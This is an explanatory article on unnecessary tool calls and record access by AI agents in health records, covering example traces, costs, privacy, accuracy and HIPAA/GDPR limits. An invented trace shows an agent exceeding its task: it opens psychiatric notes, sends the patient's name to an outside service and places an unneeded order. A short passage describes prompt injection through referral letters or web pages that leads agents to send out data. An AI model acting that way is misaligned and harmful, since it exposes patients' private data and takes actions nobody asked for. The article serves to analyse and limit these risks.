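# Unnecessary tool calls and record access by AI agents in healthcare

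## How an agent works with health records, and which of its actions are unnecessary

An AI agent in healthcare is a language model that can operate software. Given a task, it might search a patient's record, read the results, run a calculation and draft a note, choosing each step based on the one before. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it loops, calls outside tools or keeps track of a task across steps. This excludes a general-purpose model that answers a medical question in one pass.

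Agents work with records in an electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a hospital or practice keeps its patients' clinical and administrative data. These records are large. The test environment in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains five years of de-identified data on 100 Stanford patients. Even without the clinical notes, it has 785,207 entries, nearly 8,000 per patient. Most tasks need only a small part of this data, but an agent with access to all of it can open the rest just as easily. The agent opens records through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as a record search. An unnecessary action is a tool call, or part of one, that the assigned task did not require, even if it breaks no rule.

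### What hospitals use agents for

The most detailed published account of everyday use comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina, where staff gave an agent named Scout 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and August 2026. According to Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, staff asked for a summary in about 40% of those tasks, a particular piece of information in 16%, and a draft or rewrite in 16%. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the prompts. Scout works inside one patient's record per task, cites a source for each claim, and doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment. The clinician who made the request checks the output.

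Epic, the market leader in EHR software, has gone further in letting its AI tools act. Its charting tool drafts the visit note and recommends orders, and seven organisations were using it by February 2026 (TechTarget, *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, 2026). Emmie, Epic's agent for patients, helps them schedule appointments. In an interview for TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer described a tool that reads chest X-ray reports, enters an incidental finding in the record and books the follow-up visit. Since October 2026, a feature named Connectors has let Epic's agents read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026).

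Agents are usually supervised through draft and sign-off: the agent gathers chart data and prepares an order or a referral, and nothing takes effect until a clinician has reviewed it. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) place this arrangement at the top of their four-level scale in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, but they also identify the reviewer as its weak point. Studies of older decision-support software found that clinicians accepted suggestions too readily or ignored them out of alert fatigue. At Providence, a 51-hospital system, users accepted 84% of AI drafts in the first week after an upgrade, according to an executive's figure reported in Becker's Hospital Review (*Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*). That rate is about as consistent with hurried reading as with good drafts.

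### One request through the loop

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) includes logs from an agent at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, so readers can follow a real request call by call. The agent's model, GPT-4.1, ran in a cloud service that the hospital reached over a private connection. The model called tools on a server that used a copy of the hospital's data, refreshed every 24 hours, and had no direct access to the EHR. Of the five tools, four read data (basic patient information, laboratory results, bacterial cultures and antibiotic treatment) and one did a calculation, so none could change a record.

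The agent was asked for a patient's creatinine clearance, based on the test results nearest to 28 May 2024. This estimate of kidney function guides antibiotic doses. The prompt included the patient's ID, age and sex, and an example of the answer format with the made-up value 21.5.

1. The software shows the model a list of the tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes.
2. The model picks the basic-information tool and fills in the patient ID. The server, not the model, runs the query. Back come the patient's height, a weight of 77.3 kg and a list of allergies.
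3. The model calls the laboratory tool with 28 May as both start and end date. The result holds only urine tests, and the formula needs a blood value.
4. It calls the same tool again, now from 27 May to 28 May, and finds a blood creatinine of 0.86 mg/dL.
5. It passes age, sex, weight and creatinine to the calculator, receives 113.6 mL/min, and answers with that number.

The agent adds each result to the text the model reads, so the model could base the fourth step on the result of the third. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of making another call.

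The "MCP" in the system's name stands for Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which models connect to tools and data sources. It spares developers from writing a new connection for every pairing of model and hospital system. The interoperability specialist Brendan Keeler said in a panel discussion that "MCP is just an API" (Deans, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, 2026). An API is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. MCP adds no abilities of its own, so what an agent can do through it depends on which functions the hospital or vendor makes available. Epic has not yet specified which functions its incoming connections will expose.

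Keio's tools queried a database directly. Many other systems use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that represents health data as typed, linked records. Diagnoses are Condition records, prescriptions are MedicationRequests, clinical notes are DocumentReferences, and orders for tests or referrals are ServiceRequests. Laboratory results and vital signs are both Observations. An agent reads records with GET web requests and creates new ones with POST requests, so its reads and writes are easy to tell apart in a log.

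Masayoshi and colleagues tested six tasks on eight patients who had received vancomycin for a bloodstream infection with the resistant bacterium MRSA. They ran each prompt ten times and compared the outputs with physicians' answers. Looking up body weight and current antibiotics succeeded every time, but the white-cell count was wrong in half the runs for one patient. The hardest task, counting days of vancomycin after the blood cultures turned negative, failed in all ten runs for some patients. The model never picked the wrong tool, but it sometimes supplied the wrong dates or misread long results. The study is a preprint from a single hospital with very few patients. Its four error categories cover failed calls, bad arguments, misread results and bad formatting, so a run that opened more than it needed but still got the answer right would have counted as a success.

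### One question, two traces

Suppose a doctor, about to see a patient, asks an agent: "Is this patient's diabetes under control?" The example is invented. The main evidence is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, read alongside the patient's current medicines. A short trace might look like this:

1. Search Observations for HbA1c over the past twelve months. Two results: 7.0% in spring, 6.9% six weeks ago.
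2. Search active MedicationRequests. Result: metformin and a blood-pressure tablet.

The agent answers that HbA1c has held steady at about 7% on metformin, and gives the dates. Now a longer trace, ending in the same answer:

1. Open the Patient record. Result: name, address, telephone number, next of kin.
2. Search all Observations for the past ten years. Result: several thousand entries.
3. Open all clinical notes, including those from a psychiatrist.
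4. Search Observations for HbA1c over the past twelve months.
5. Search active MedicationRequests.
6. Query an outside guideline service for the HbA1c target, with the patient's name and record number in the text of the query.
7. Create a ServiceRequest for a new HbA1c test.

Only step 5, reading the medicine list, was fully necessary. The agent didn't need the contact details in step 1, because where the patient lives is irrelevant to the question. The psychiatric notes are a harder case, because some antipsychotic medicines raise blood sugar, but the medicine list would show such a drug, and this one does not. If the agent had done step 5 first and found an antipsychotic, it would have had a reason to open those notes.

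Step 2 is a query that is too wide. It requests the right type of record but doesn't specify a test, and it covers more time than the task needs. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, Observations make up about 72% of all entries, so an unfiltered search for them opens most of the record. In one run in the Keio logs, the model was asked for the white-cell count closest to 22 April and requested everything since 1 January. The request matched 2,513 records, exceeding the limit of 1,000, and returned an error. The model then advised the user to try a shorter period, though it could have done so itself. In a successful run, it had requested one month. Users also set windows too wide. In May 2026, almost a third of Scout tasks covered the patient's entire history because users had selected that option, which Duke has since replaced with a two-year window.

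Step 4 is a repeated read, because step 2 had already returned both values. But not every repeated read is unnecessary. Results change during a hospital stay, and getting a fresh potassium level before ordering potassium is good practice. The successful creatinine run above also covered 28 May twice, because its second search overlapped the first by a day. A simple count of repeated reads would include this overlap, but it isn't a concern.

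In step 6, the lookup itself may be sensible, but the argument sent contains more than it needs to, because a guideline service can return an HbA1c target without the patient's identity. The definition includes parts of calls to cover cases like this. Results can also contain unnecessary data that the model didn't choose to request. Keio's weight lookup returned allergies, height and body mass index along with the weight. The hospital had built one tool for all of them, so the model couldn't request the weight alone.

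Step 7 is an unneeded order. One of the tasks that Jiang and colleagues wrote makes the need explicit by telling the agent to report the last HbA1c and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. Under that rule, an order after six weeks is unnecessary, while the same order after fourteen months is required. Other clinics will want a shorter interval, but someone has to state one, because the call looks the same whether or not the test is needed.

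### Authorised, relevant, necessary, harmful

The doctor may have been entitled to see everything in the long trace, but that settles only one of four questions about it, and the answers differ.

| Action | Authorised? | Relevant? | Necessary? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the past year's HbA1c | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read HbA1c from ten years ago | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Read the home address | Yes | No | No | Depends where it goes next |
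| Read the medicines without permission to do so | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, but still a breach |
| Order a second HbA1c after six weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Mildly: a needle and a bill |

Authorisation determines whether a user may open a particular record through an agent. Duke's security reviewers tested this in Scout by trying to extract one patient's data from within another patient's chart, and could not. The result is reassuring about the boundary between patients, but it does not show how much of the permitted chart a given task required.

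Data are relevant if they bear on the question at all, which is a weak test because in medicine nearly everything is at least slightly related to everything else. A tool call or record is necessary only if the agent could not have done the task to the same standard without it. US privacy law has a similar test, the minimum necessary standard, but it exempts treatment. The fairest way to judge necessity is by the information the agent had just before the call. Keio's search of 28 May found only urine tests, but it was a reasonable first step because the prompt specified results as close to that day as possible.

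Harm depends on an action's consequences, so an unnecessary read of a record may do no harm, while a necessary prescription may cause a bad reaction. The fourth row of the table is the difficult case because the agent needs something it is not permitted to have. It should stop and say what is missing.

### Lookups that seem redundant, and lookups that never happen

In a hospital, a tool call can be useful even if the model could have answered from memory, though for general knowledge outside medicine such a call is often unnecessary. GPT-4.1 may well know the creatinine formula, but Keio gave it a calculator, which returns the same output for the same inputs every time. Duke had a related problem in April 2026. Clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals were plausible enough that only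 readers familiar with clinical documentation caught the errors. Duke responded by having the model copy medication information word for word and forbidding dose calculations. A lookup also gives the clinician a source to check, which an answer from memory does not, even when it is correct. A call to a current dosing reference can therefore be worth making when the model already "knows" the dose, provided that the query doesn't identify the patient.

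Making too few calls is at least as serious a failure as making too many. In another run of the creatinine task, for the same patient, the model made fewer calls. It received the urine results from 28 May and stopped without making a second search. It answered 21.5, the placeholder from the prompt's example. The correct value was 113.6. A clearance of 21.5 would suggest badly impaired kidneys, and a doctor who believed it might well give too little of an antibiotic.

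Larger tests partly support this. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 100 long tasks adapted from real consultations, on a test server holding de-identified and deliberately altered Stanford records. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks with about 42 tool calls per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% with about 25. Opus sometimes contradicted the chart, in one case describing a patient as not taking a type of stomach medicine that the record listed. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5's deeper searching kept it closer to the data. In both models, most retrieval failures involved information that the agent had never looked up. Agents also commonly put the right order in their notes but never created it.

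However, making more calls doesn't guarantee a higher completion rate. Kimi-K2.6 also made about 42 calls per task and completed 17% of tasks. The benchmark can't show how many of GPT-5.5's calls were unnecessary, because its checkpoints cover retrieval of the required data, reasoning, orders and documentation, but not whether the agent opened records it didn't need.

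## What unnecessary actions cost: privacy, money, delay and mistakes

In the long diabetes trace, the doctor gets a correct answer, which doesn't show that the agent also opened a psychiatrist's notes. Opening them still reduced the patient's privacy. The losses from unnecessary actions vary greatly by type. An unnecessary record search uses cents' worth of computing, and an unnecessary scan can cost hundreds of dollars, but there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on exposing a psychiatric history.

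### Where a record goes after the agent reads it

The tool server copies the psychiatric notes from the EHR into its reply, and the agent software adds the reply to the model's context, which is all the text the model processes on a given call. If the model runs in the cloud, as GPT-4.1 did at Keio, the notes then leave the hospital's systems. The software usually resends the whole context on every later call, so the notes are sent again each time. In the long trace, one request for the notes would send them to the provider's servers five times.

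How long the model provider keeps the data it receives depends on its contract with the hospital. Providers also cache repeated text so that they can charge less for it. The cache lasted five minutes in the pricing tier that *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured with coding agents.

The hospital often makes its own copy. Agent software commonly stores a trace of each session, with every call and result, so that developers can find faults. Such traces are detailed enough that Weinberger and Hozez could use stored transcripts to work out what each component of 1,212 coding sessions had cost. In a hospital, an engineer who can open a trace like that could read the psychiatric notes without logging in to the EHR, so the EHR's access rules would not restrict the reading and its audit log would not record it.

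Long sessions produce further copies. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, used agent software that replaces older events with a model-written summary once a session passes 240 events. Such a summary might keep the words "history of psychosis" after the notes themselves have dropped out of the context. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and can later reveal to one user what they stored while working for another. The model also writes its tool calls from whatever its context contains, so the guideline query in step 6 could have included a psychiatric diagnosis along with the patient's name.

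*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research, lists six channels through which an agent can leak data: the queries it writes, the results it receives, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its memory and its final answer. A filter on the final answer covers only the last of these. Much of the surveyed research is in preprints, and little of it comes from hospitals, but clinical agents use the same channels.

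### Access without disclosure

If none of these copies ever leaks, the patient has arguably lost nothing, since no person read the notes and the answer didn't mention them. Doctors skim charts too, and few patients would object to a glance that helped with their care.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Lahjouji and Colaco describe, gives a reason to disagree. Under this theory, privacy depends not only on secrecy but also on whether information is shared in a way that fits the setting in which the person gave it. The patient told a psychiatrist about a breakdown to get treatment for it. Sending that account to a software company's servers to answer a question about blood sugar doesn't fit that purpose, even if the servers are secure.

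An agent's stored trace keeps every word of a chart it reads, whereas a doctor who skims the chart forgets most of it by evening. Each stored copy adds to what a future breach would expose, and the hospital has to protect, search and eventually delete it. Even without a leak, a patient who learns that an agent opens their psychiatric notes for any routine question might tell the next psychiatrist less, and their care would then suffer. It is unknown how often this happens with AI agents.

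Exposing records about mental health, reproductive health or addiction is especially risky because other people can act on what they learn. An employer might pass over someone who has been in rehab, a former partner might use a psychiatric admission in a custody dispute, and in some places a record of an abortion could interest a prosecutor. An agent can come across this information without opening the psychiatrist's notes. An unfiltered search of Observations can return pregnancy tests and drug screens along with the HbA1c, and a medicine list that includes methadone or lithium can suggest addiction or mental illness. In the diabetes example, the agent needed the medicine list to answer properly, so some exposure would have been unavoidable, but the ten-year search exposed the same kinds of information without contributing to the answer.

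### What each result costs to carry

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Because the software resends earlier results, an agent pays for each result several times. Suppose the opening text (instructions, tool descriptions and the question) takes *s* tokens, and each of *n* tool calls returns *r* tokens. Leaving aside what the model itself writes, the total that it processes is

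(*n* + 1)*s* + *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With an opening of 5,000 tokens and results of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls require 165,000 tokens and twenty calls require 525,000, so doubling the calls more than triples the total.

Caching lowers the price of sending the same tokens again. At the rates that Weinberger and Hozez confirmed against actual bills, a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price when it first enters the cache and 0.1 times the normal price on each later call. A result fetched early costs more than the same result fetched at the end because it is billed again on each later call.

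The cost estimates for the two diabetes traces use invented token counts: 5,000 for the opening text, 1,000 each for the contact details, the HbA1c results, the medicine list and the order confirmation, 2,000 for the guideline, 30,000 for the clinical notes and 40,000 for ten years of Observations in a compact format. They also assume a price of $4 per million input tokens, since list prices vary by model and change often. The daily figures are based on 220 requests, roughly the daily average for Duke's Scout over its first year.

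| | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 7 |
| Input tokens processed | 18,000 | 449,000 |
| One request, no caching | $0.07 | $1.80 |
| One request, with caching | $0.04 | $0.55 |
| 220 requests a day, no caching | $16 | $395 |
| 220 requests a day, with caching | $9 | $121 |

The long trace makes three and a half times as many tool calls but processes 25 times as many tokens. With caching, the two wide reads (all Observations and all notes) account for $0.48 of the $0.55. The repeated HbA1c search costs less than a cent. Counting unneeded calls would give these reads equal weight, although one costs about 45 times as much as the other. At Scout's volume, the difference between the traces is about $41,000 a year with caching and $139,000 without it. The cached figure assumes that calls follow each other quickly. If a clinician takes ten minutes to approve a step, a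 five-minute cache will have expired and the next call is billed at full price.

Tool results may account for a much smaller share of the bill in other systems. In the coding sessions that Weinberger and Hozez analysed, tool outputs made up only 3.3% of the cost, while the fixed instructions and tool descriptions made up about 75%. Their most aggressive compression software cut tool output by 38.4%, yet the bill rose by 6.8%. Compression could remove text that the agent needed, and each repeated search sends the whole context again. Weinberger and Hozez both work for the company PointFive, and none of their tasks were medical. Hospital records can be far longer than typical coding tool output, so a hospital would have to check its own traces before assuming either pattern.

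Delay grows with the number of calls, too. If each model call takes four seconds, the short trace takes 12 seconds and the long one 32. Over 220 requests a day, the extra 20 seconds per request adds up to about 73 minutes of waiting for clinicians.

In 2026, Finley and colleagues measured the cost of longer healthcare tasks by giving agents 50 of them, such as denial appeals, medication reviews and discharge decisions. Professionals would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average to complete each one. Across 30 model configurations, the mean cost per attempt ranged from $0.02 to $8.70. The best performer, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $7.10 per attempt and processed 9.8 million tokens, 94% of which came from the cache. At the assumed price of $4, this mix of cached and uncached tokens would cost about $6.60 before any charge for output, so the assumption is at least the right order of magnitude.

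Opus 5.5 met every grading criterion in 24.7% of attempts, or about $29 per fully successful attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive configuration, did so in 9.6%, so higher spending did not reliably produce better work. The workspaces deliberately contained irrelevant files (in one urgent-care task, seven of the nine documents were administrative forms), but Finley and colleagues reported total costs and did not separate the cost of reading those files.

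### Tests that add little to the diagnosis

For an agent that orders tests, computing is a negligible part of the cost. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft converted 304 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. They put the cost of running a model at about $0.15 per case, while the tests it ordered cost thousands of dollars.

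Each case opens with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case never mentioned a test, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis. Software matches each test to a US billing code and looks up its price in one health system's 2023 price list, with a flat $300 for each visit.

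The team also built MAI-DxO, a cost-aware system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One proposes tests, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In the budgeted version, the panel can cancel an order after seeing its estimated cost.

| | Correct diagnoses | Test cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
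| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most useful comparison is between plain o3 and the budgeted panel, because both use the same model. Their accuracy was nearly equal, but plain o3 spent about $5,450 more per case. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, spent $3,431 on tests including a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitiser, then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and spent $795.

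The physicians' low score is weak evidence of how doctors perform at work. Most of the 21 were in primary care, and during the exercise they could not use colleagues, search engines or reference books. They also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the exercise could not measure how often a system orders tests for someone who needs none, which is the main worry for an everyday clinic. The prices also leave out discomfort, risk and waiting time.

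Later work casts doubt on whether MAI-DxO's savings carry over to other models. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three models other than o3 on 200 exam-style cases and 200 cases from real hospital records. With DeepSeek-V3 on the exam-style cases, MAI-DxO spent $2,460 per case, more than twice the plain model's $1,062. With the smaller Llama-3.3, its diagnostic score fell to 5.38 out of 10. The paper's own system, which scores possible diagnoses and tests against a map of diseases, symptoms and test costs, spent $537 with DeepSeek-V3. Across models and datasets, it lowered test costs by 20% to 54% and made more correct diagnoses. Because the paper tested MAI-DxO as a competitor to its own method, an independent comparison would be useful.

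Training can also make a model order tests more selectively. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built practice cases from 2,896 published case reports and trained models on step-by-step diagnoses. It then estimated test costs for 100 simulated rare-disease cases using US Medicare and Medicaid fee schedules. OpenAI's o3-mini ordered tests worth $1,162 per case and got 62% of the diagnoses right. The trained 27-billion-parameter model ordered tests worth $1,011 per case and got 70% right.

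Before training, the same model cost even less, $841, but got only 46% of diagnoses right. Each correct diagnosis therefore cost about $1,830 with the untrained model, $1,870 with o3-mini and $1,440 with the trained one. Nori and colleagues saw the same "false economy" in weaker models, which considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others.

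In a separate comparison, a single clinician reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had produced each one, and judged 35.8% of o3-mini's tests redundant, against 18.4% for a smaller model trained on the same data. The cost estimates were added later and were not part of the peer-reviewed paper. The simulator also returns "unavailable" for any test that the original case report didn't mention, even if the test was sensible.

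Two problems from the training runs would matter in a hospital. The model sometimes reordered a test under a different name, which a simple search for duplicate orders would miss. Without a correction, it also tended to order the same common panels for every patient, whatever the complaint.

### How irrelevant records lead to wrong answers

Besides costing money, a wide search can lead to a wrong answer if the extra text includes stale data. Suppose the Keio agent had searched years of weights and picked 95 kg from an old visit instead of the current 77.3 kg. In the usual formula, creatinine clearance rises in proportion to weight, so the answer would have been about 140 mL/min instead of 114, and it would not have looked wrong.

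Irrelevant text can also make a model less accurate. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one question, a confused man smells of alcohol, and the added sentence mentions that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar. Sentences about third parties lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model. Accuracy dropped by 10.6% on average for general open models and 3.7% for proprietary models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

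Extra lookups of good sources can have a similar effect. When Vishwanath and colleagues supplied excerpts from a standard medical textbook, most models did worse, with changes ranging from a 10.3% drop to a 1.9% gain. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts checked answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 with and without retrieved passages, and both models' answers were less factual with the passages. Statements that cited a relevant passage were reliable (97.1% correct for GPT-4o), but those that cited an irrelevant one were less accurate. An unneeded call to a guideline service may therefore make an answer worse even if the guideline is correct.

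*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by choosing the most misleading sentence for each question from many candidates. Nine open models, including medical ones, lost 19 to 32 percentage points. In one chain of reasoning, the model identified the added sentence as a red herring but still used it as a clue. *EXCISE* recovered much of the loss by finding the suspicious sentence and blocking the model's attention to it, but that requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a proprietary model doesn't have.

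These exam questions contain sentences designed to mislead, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary chart. Tests with more realistic records show smaller effects for the strongest models. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), models read a chest X-ray alongside up to five earlier reports irrelevant to the task. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while general-purpose open models were the most sensitive. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025) reports the same pattern on neurosurgery questions, with drops of 1.4% to 6.7% for proprietary models and 5.6% to 20.4% for general open ones. Some hospitals will prefer to run an open model on their own machines to keep records away from an outside provider. These results suggest that they have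 more reason than others to keep irrelevant records out of the model's context.

Longer histories also tend to make answers worse, though not for every model. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), accuracy on obstetric and gynaecological decisions fell steadily as the supplied history grew, and the models' explanations made less use of the relevant evidence. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several larger models lost only a little accuracy across records of about 1,400 to 26,700 tokens, while a small one declined sharply. Patients with long records are often sicker and harder to assess, so neither result shows that length itself caused the decline.

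In all of these experiments, researchers chose what the model received, so the results don't show whether an agent would handle irrelevant material better or worse if it fetched the material itself. It might do better because it has a record of what it searched for, or worse because it has already selected the material as possibly relevant.

Each extra source an agent reads may also contain false information or text planted by an outsider. A model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a referral letter, a patient's message or a web page can work as a command. Lahjouji and Colaco cite research in which untrusted text made agents send out data they had access to. The risk per document may be tiny, but it grows with the number of documents read. If one document in a thousand contained such text, an agent would encounter it in about 0.5% of tasks if it read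 five documents per task, and in almost 10% if it read a hundred.

### Entries that stay in the chart

Data from an unneeded read may remain in a trace or the agent's memory after the session ends, but the hospital can delete both. An unneeded entry in the chart is harder to undo because other people act on it. If nobody cancels the repeat HbA1c order from the long trace, a nurse draws the blood, the laboratory runs the test, and a clinician reads the result. A value slightly above the previous one may be normal variation, but it could still prompt a call to the patient or a change of dose.

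An unnecessary note can spread an error to later readers. Suppose an agent is asked only for a summary but also adds "possible bipolar disorder" to the problem list, based on a passing remark in an old note. The next clinician or agent then finds it where diagnoses are normally listed. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes this as a recursive problem, in which model-written notes accumulate in the chart, later models take them as input, and repetition and errors could grow with each round. Even an accurate paragraph, if it isn't needed, lengthens the history that later clinicians and agents have to read.

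### The cost of reading too little

An agent can also open too little of a record. A model with a partial record can still produce a fluent answer, and *MedBeads* (2026) points out that a reader may then struggle to tell what came from the chart and what the model filled in. The Keio run that stopped after one search cost little and exposed little patient data, but its answer was badly wrong.

At the prices used above, reading a patient's allergy list of perhaps 500 tokens and carrying it through five more calls costs about a third of a cent. If skipping the list led to one serious reaction in every 100,000 prescriptions, and each reaction cost $20,000 to treat, the expected loss would be 20 cents per prescription. That is more than fifty times the cost of the read, without counting the harm to the patient. The probability is invented, but it would have to be dozens of times lower before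 skipping the list saved money. An agent that prescribes should therefore always check allergies.

By the same arithmetic, computing costs are a weak argument for limiting what an agent reads. Wide searching at 48 cents per request would pay for itself if it prevented one $20,000 harm in 40,000 requests. Privacy and accuracy are better reasons. The allergy list is short, reveals relatively little and bears on every prescription, whereas ten years of psychiatric notes reveal a great deal and rarely bear on blood sugar. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) supports selective reading for most questions, since models did better with only the most relevant passages than with all the notes. The full notes worked better when the answer depended on how a patient's condition had developed over time.

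The balance is different for tests because an extra scan costs money and may carry risks. The cheapest safe habit is often to ask the patient or read the chart before ordering anything, which can mean reading more of the chart than the request mentions. In one of Finley and colleagues' tasks, an urgent-care clinician asks for a check of the laboratory results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial paralysis. The chart also records slurred speech, and neck pain that began after the patient moved heavy furniture, which together raise the possibility of a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol had this information and noted that the cause could be vascular, but still found the discharge reasonable. A Grok model with the same record recommended holding the patient for emergency imaging. An agent restricted to the laboratory results could have completed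 the check the clinician asked for, but would have missed these warning signs.

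## Stating which data and actions each task needs

Nobody can tell whether an agent read too much until someone has stated what the task required. Privacy law defines some of those requirements, but fewer than the phrase "minimum necessary" suggests, and the hospital has to define the others.

### What HIPAA requires, and where treatment falls

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects individually identifiable health information, which it calls protected health information (PHI). Its minimum necessary standard (Code of Federal Regulations, Title 45, section 164.502(b), 2019) requires hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle PHI for them to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. Of the standard's six exceptions, the most important for clinical agents covers disclosures to a healthcare provider, or requests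 by one, for treatment. The others cover disclosures to the patient, uses that the patient has authorised, disclosures to the government for enforcement, uses that another law requires, and uses needed to comply with HIPAA's own rules.

Section 164.514(d), in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires a hospital to identify the categories of PHI each class of staff needs for their work, and under what conditions, and to make reasonable efforts to limit their access to those categories. Recurring disclosures and requests can follow a standard protocol, while unusual ones need written criteria and individual review. The hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified needing all of it.

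Under *FAQ 208* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), exchanges of records between providers for treatment are exempt from the minimum necessary standard. A hospital's own use of its records for treatment is still subject to the standard, so the common summary "treatment is exempt" is too broad. The duty is light, though, because HHS lets hospitals adopt role-based policies that open entire records to the staff who treat patients. Under HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, nobody has to review each use as long as the policy states explicitly which roles need the whole record and why.

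In the long diabetes trace, then, the agent probably broke no HIPAA rule by opening the psychiatrist's notes, as long as it was acting for a doctor whose role allowed access to the whole chart. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but only to notes on counselling conversations that the clinician keeps separate from the rest of the record. Diagnoses, medicines and treatment plans are not included.

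The guideline query that contained the patient's name is harder to defend. A guideline service is not a healthcare provider, so the treatment exception doesn't appear to cover sending it a name that the query didn't need. If an outside company handles PHI for the hospital, as the company running the model often does, HHS requires the contract between them to limit the company's uses of and requests for PHI in line with the hospital's minimum necessary policies, so if those policies are vague, the contract's limits will be too.

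The regulation refers to persons in the workforce, so the hospital has to decide how it applies to an agent. The hospital can give the agent the same access as the doctor who uses it, or treat it as a separate class of user with access to narrower categories of information. Using the doctor's access is simpler, but a role-based policy relies partly on human limits, such as a doctor's lack of time to read most of a long chart. An agent can fetch the whole chart in one search.

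That is a good reason for a hospital to go beyond the law and require each tool call to be necessary for the task. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tests agents against such a rule, which it describes as a stricter rule that an institution may impose on automated agents, rather than a legal test. An agent that breaks the rule has violated hospital policy, which may justify changing or withdrawing the agent even if no regulator would act.

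### Data minimisation under the GDPR

European law is stricter by default. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, with no general exception for treatment. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless one of several conditions applies. One condition covers diagnosis and care by professionals bound to secrecy, so hospitals can use patient records without asking for consent each time, but the Article 5 limit still applies. The UK's version of the GDPR keeps both articles.

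A European hospital would therefore find it harder to justify access to the psychiatric notes in the diabetes example. But if it describes the purpose as "patient care", almost any record seems necessary, while "report whether HbA1c is on target" needs two kinds of record. Article 5 also requires the hospital to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult if it never wrote down the narrower purpose.

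Regulators began to address agents directly in early 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report of what it called "early thoughts" in January, though the legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the report is explicitly not guidance. One risk it raises is purpose creep, in which data collected for one purpose is used for another. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the ICO links both purpose creep and excessive data use to open-ended tasks.

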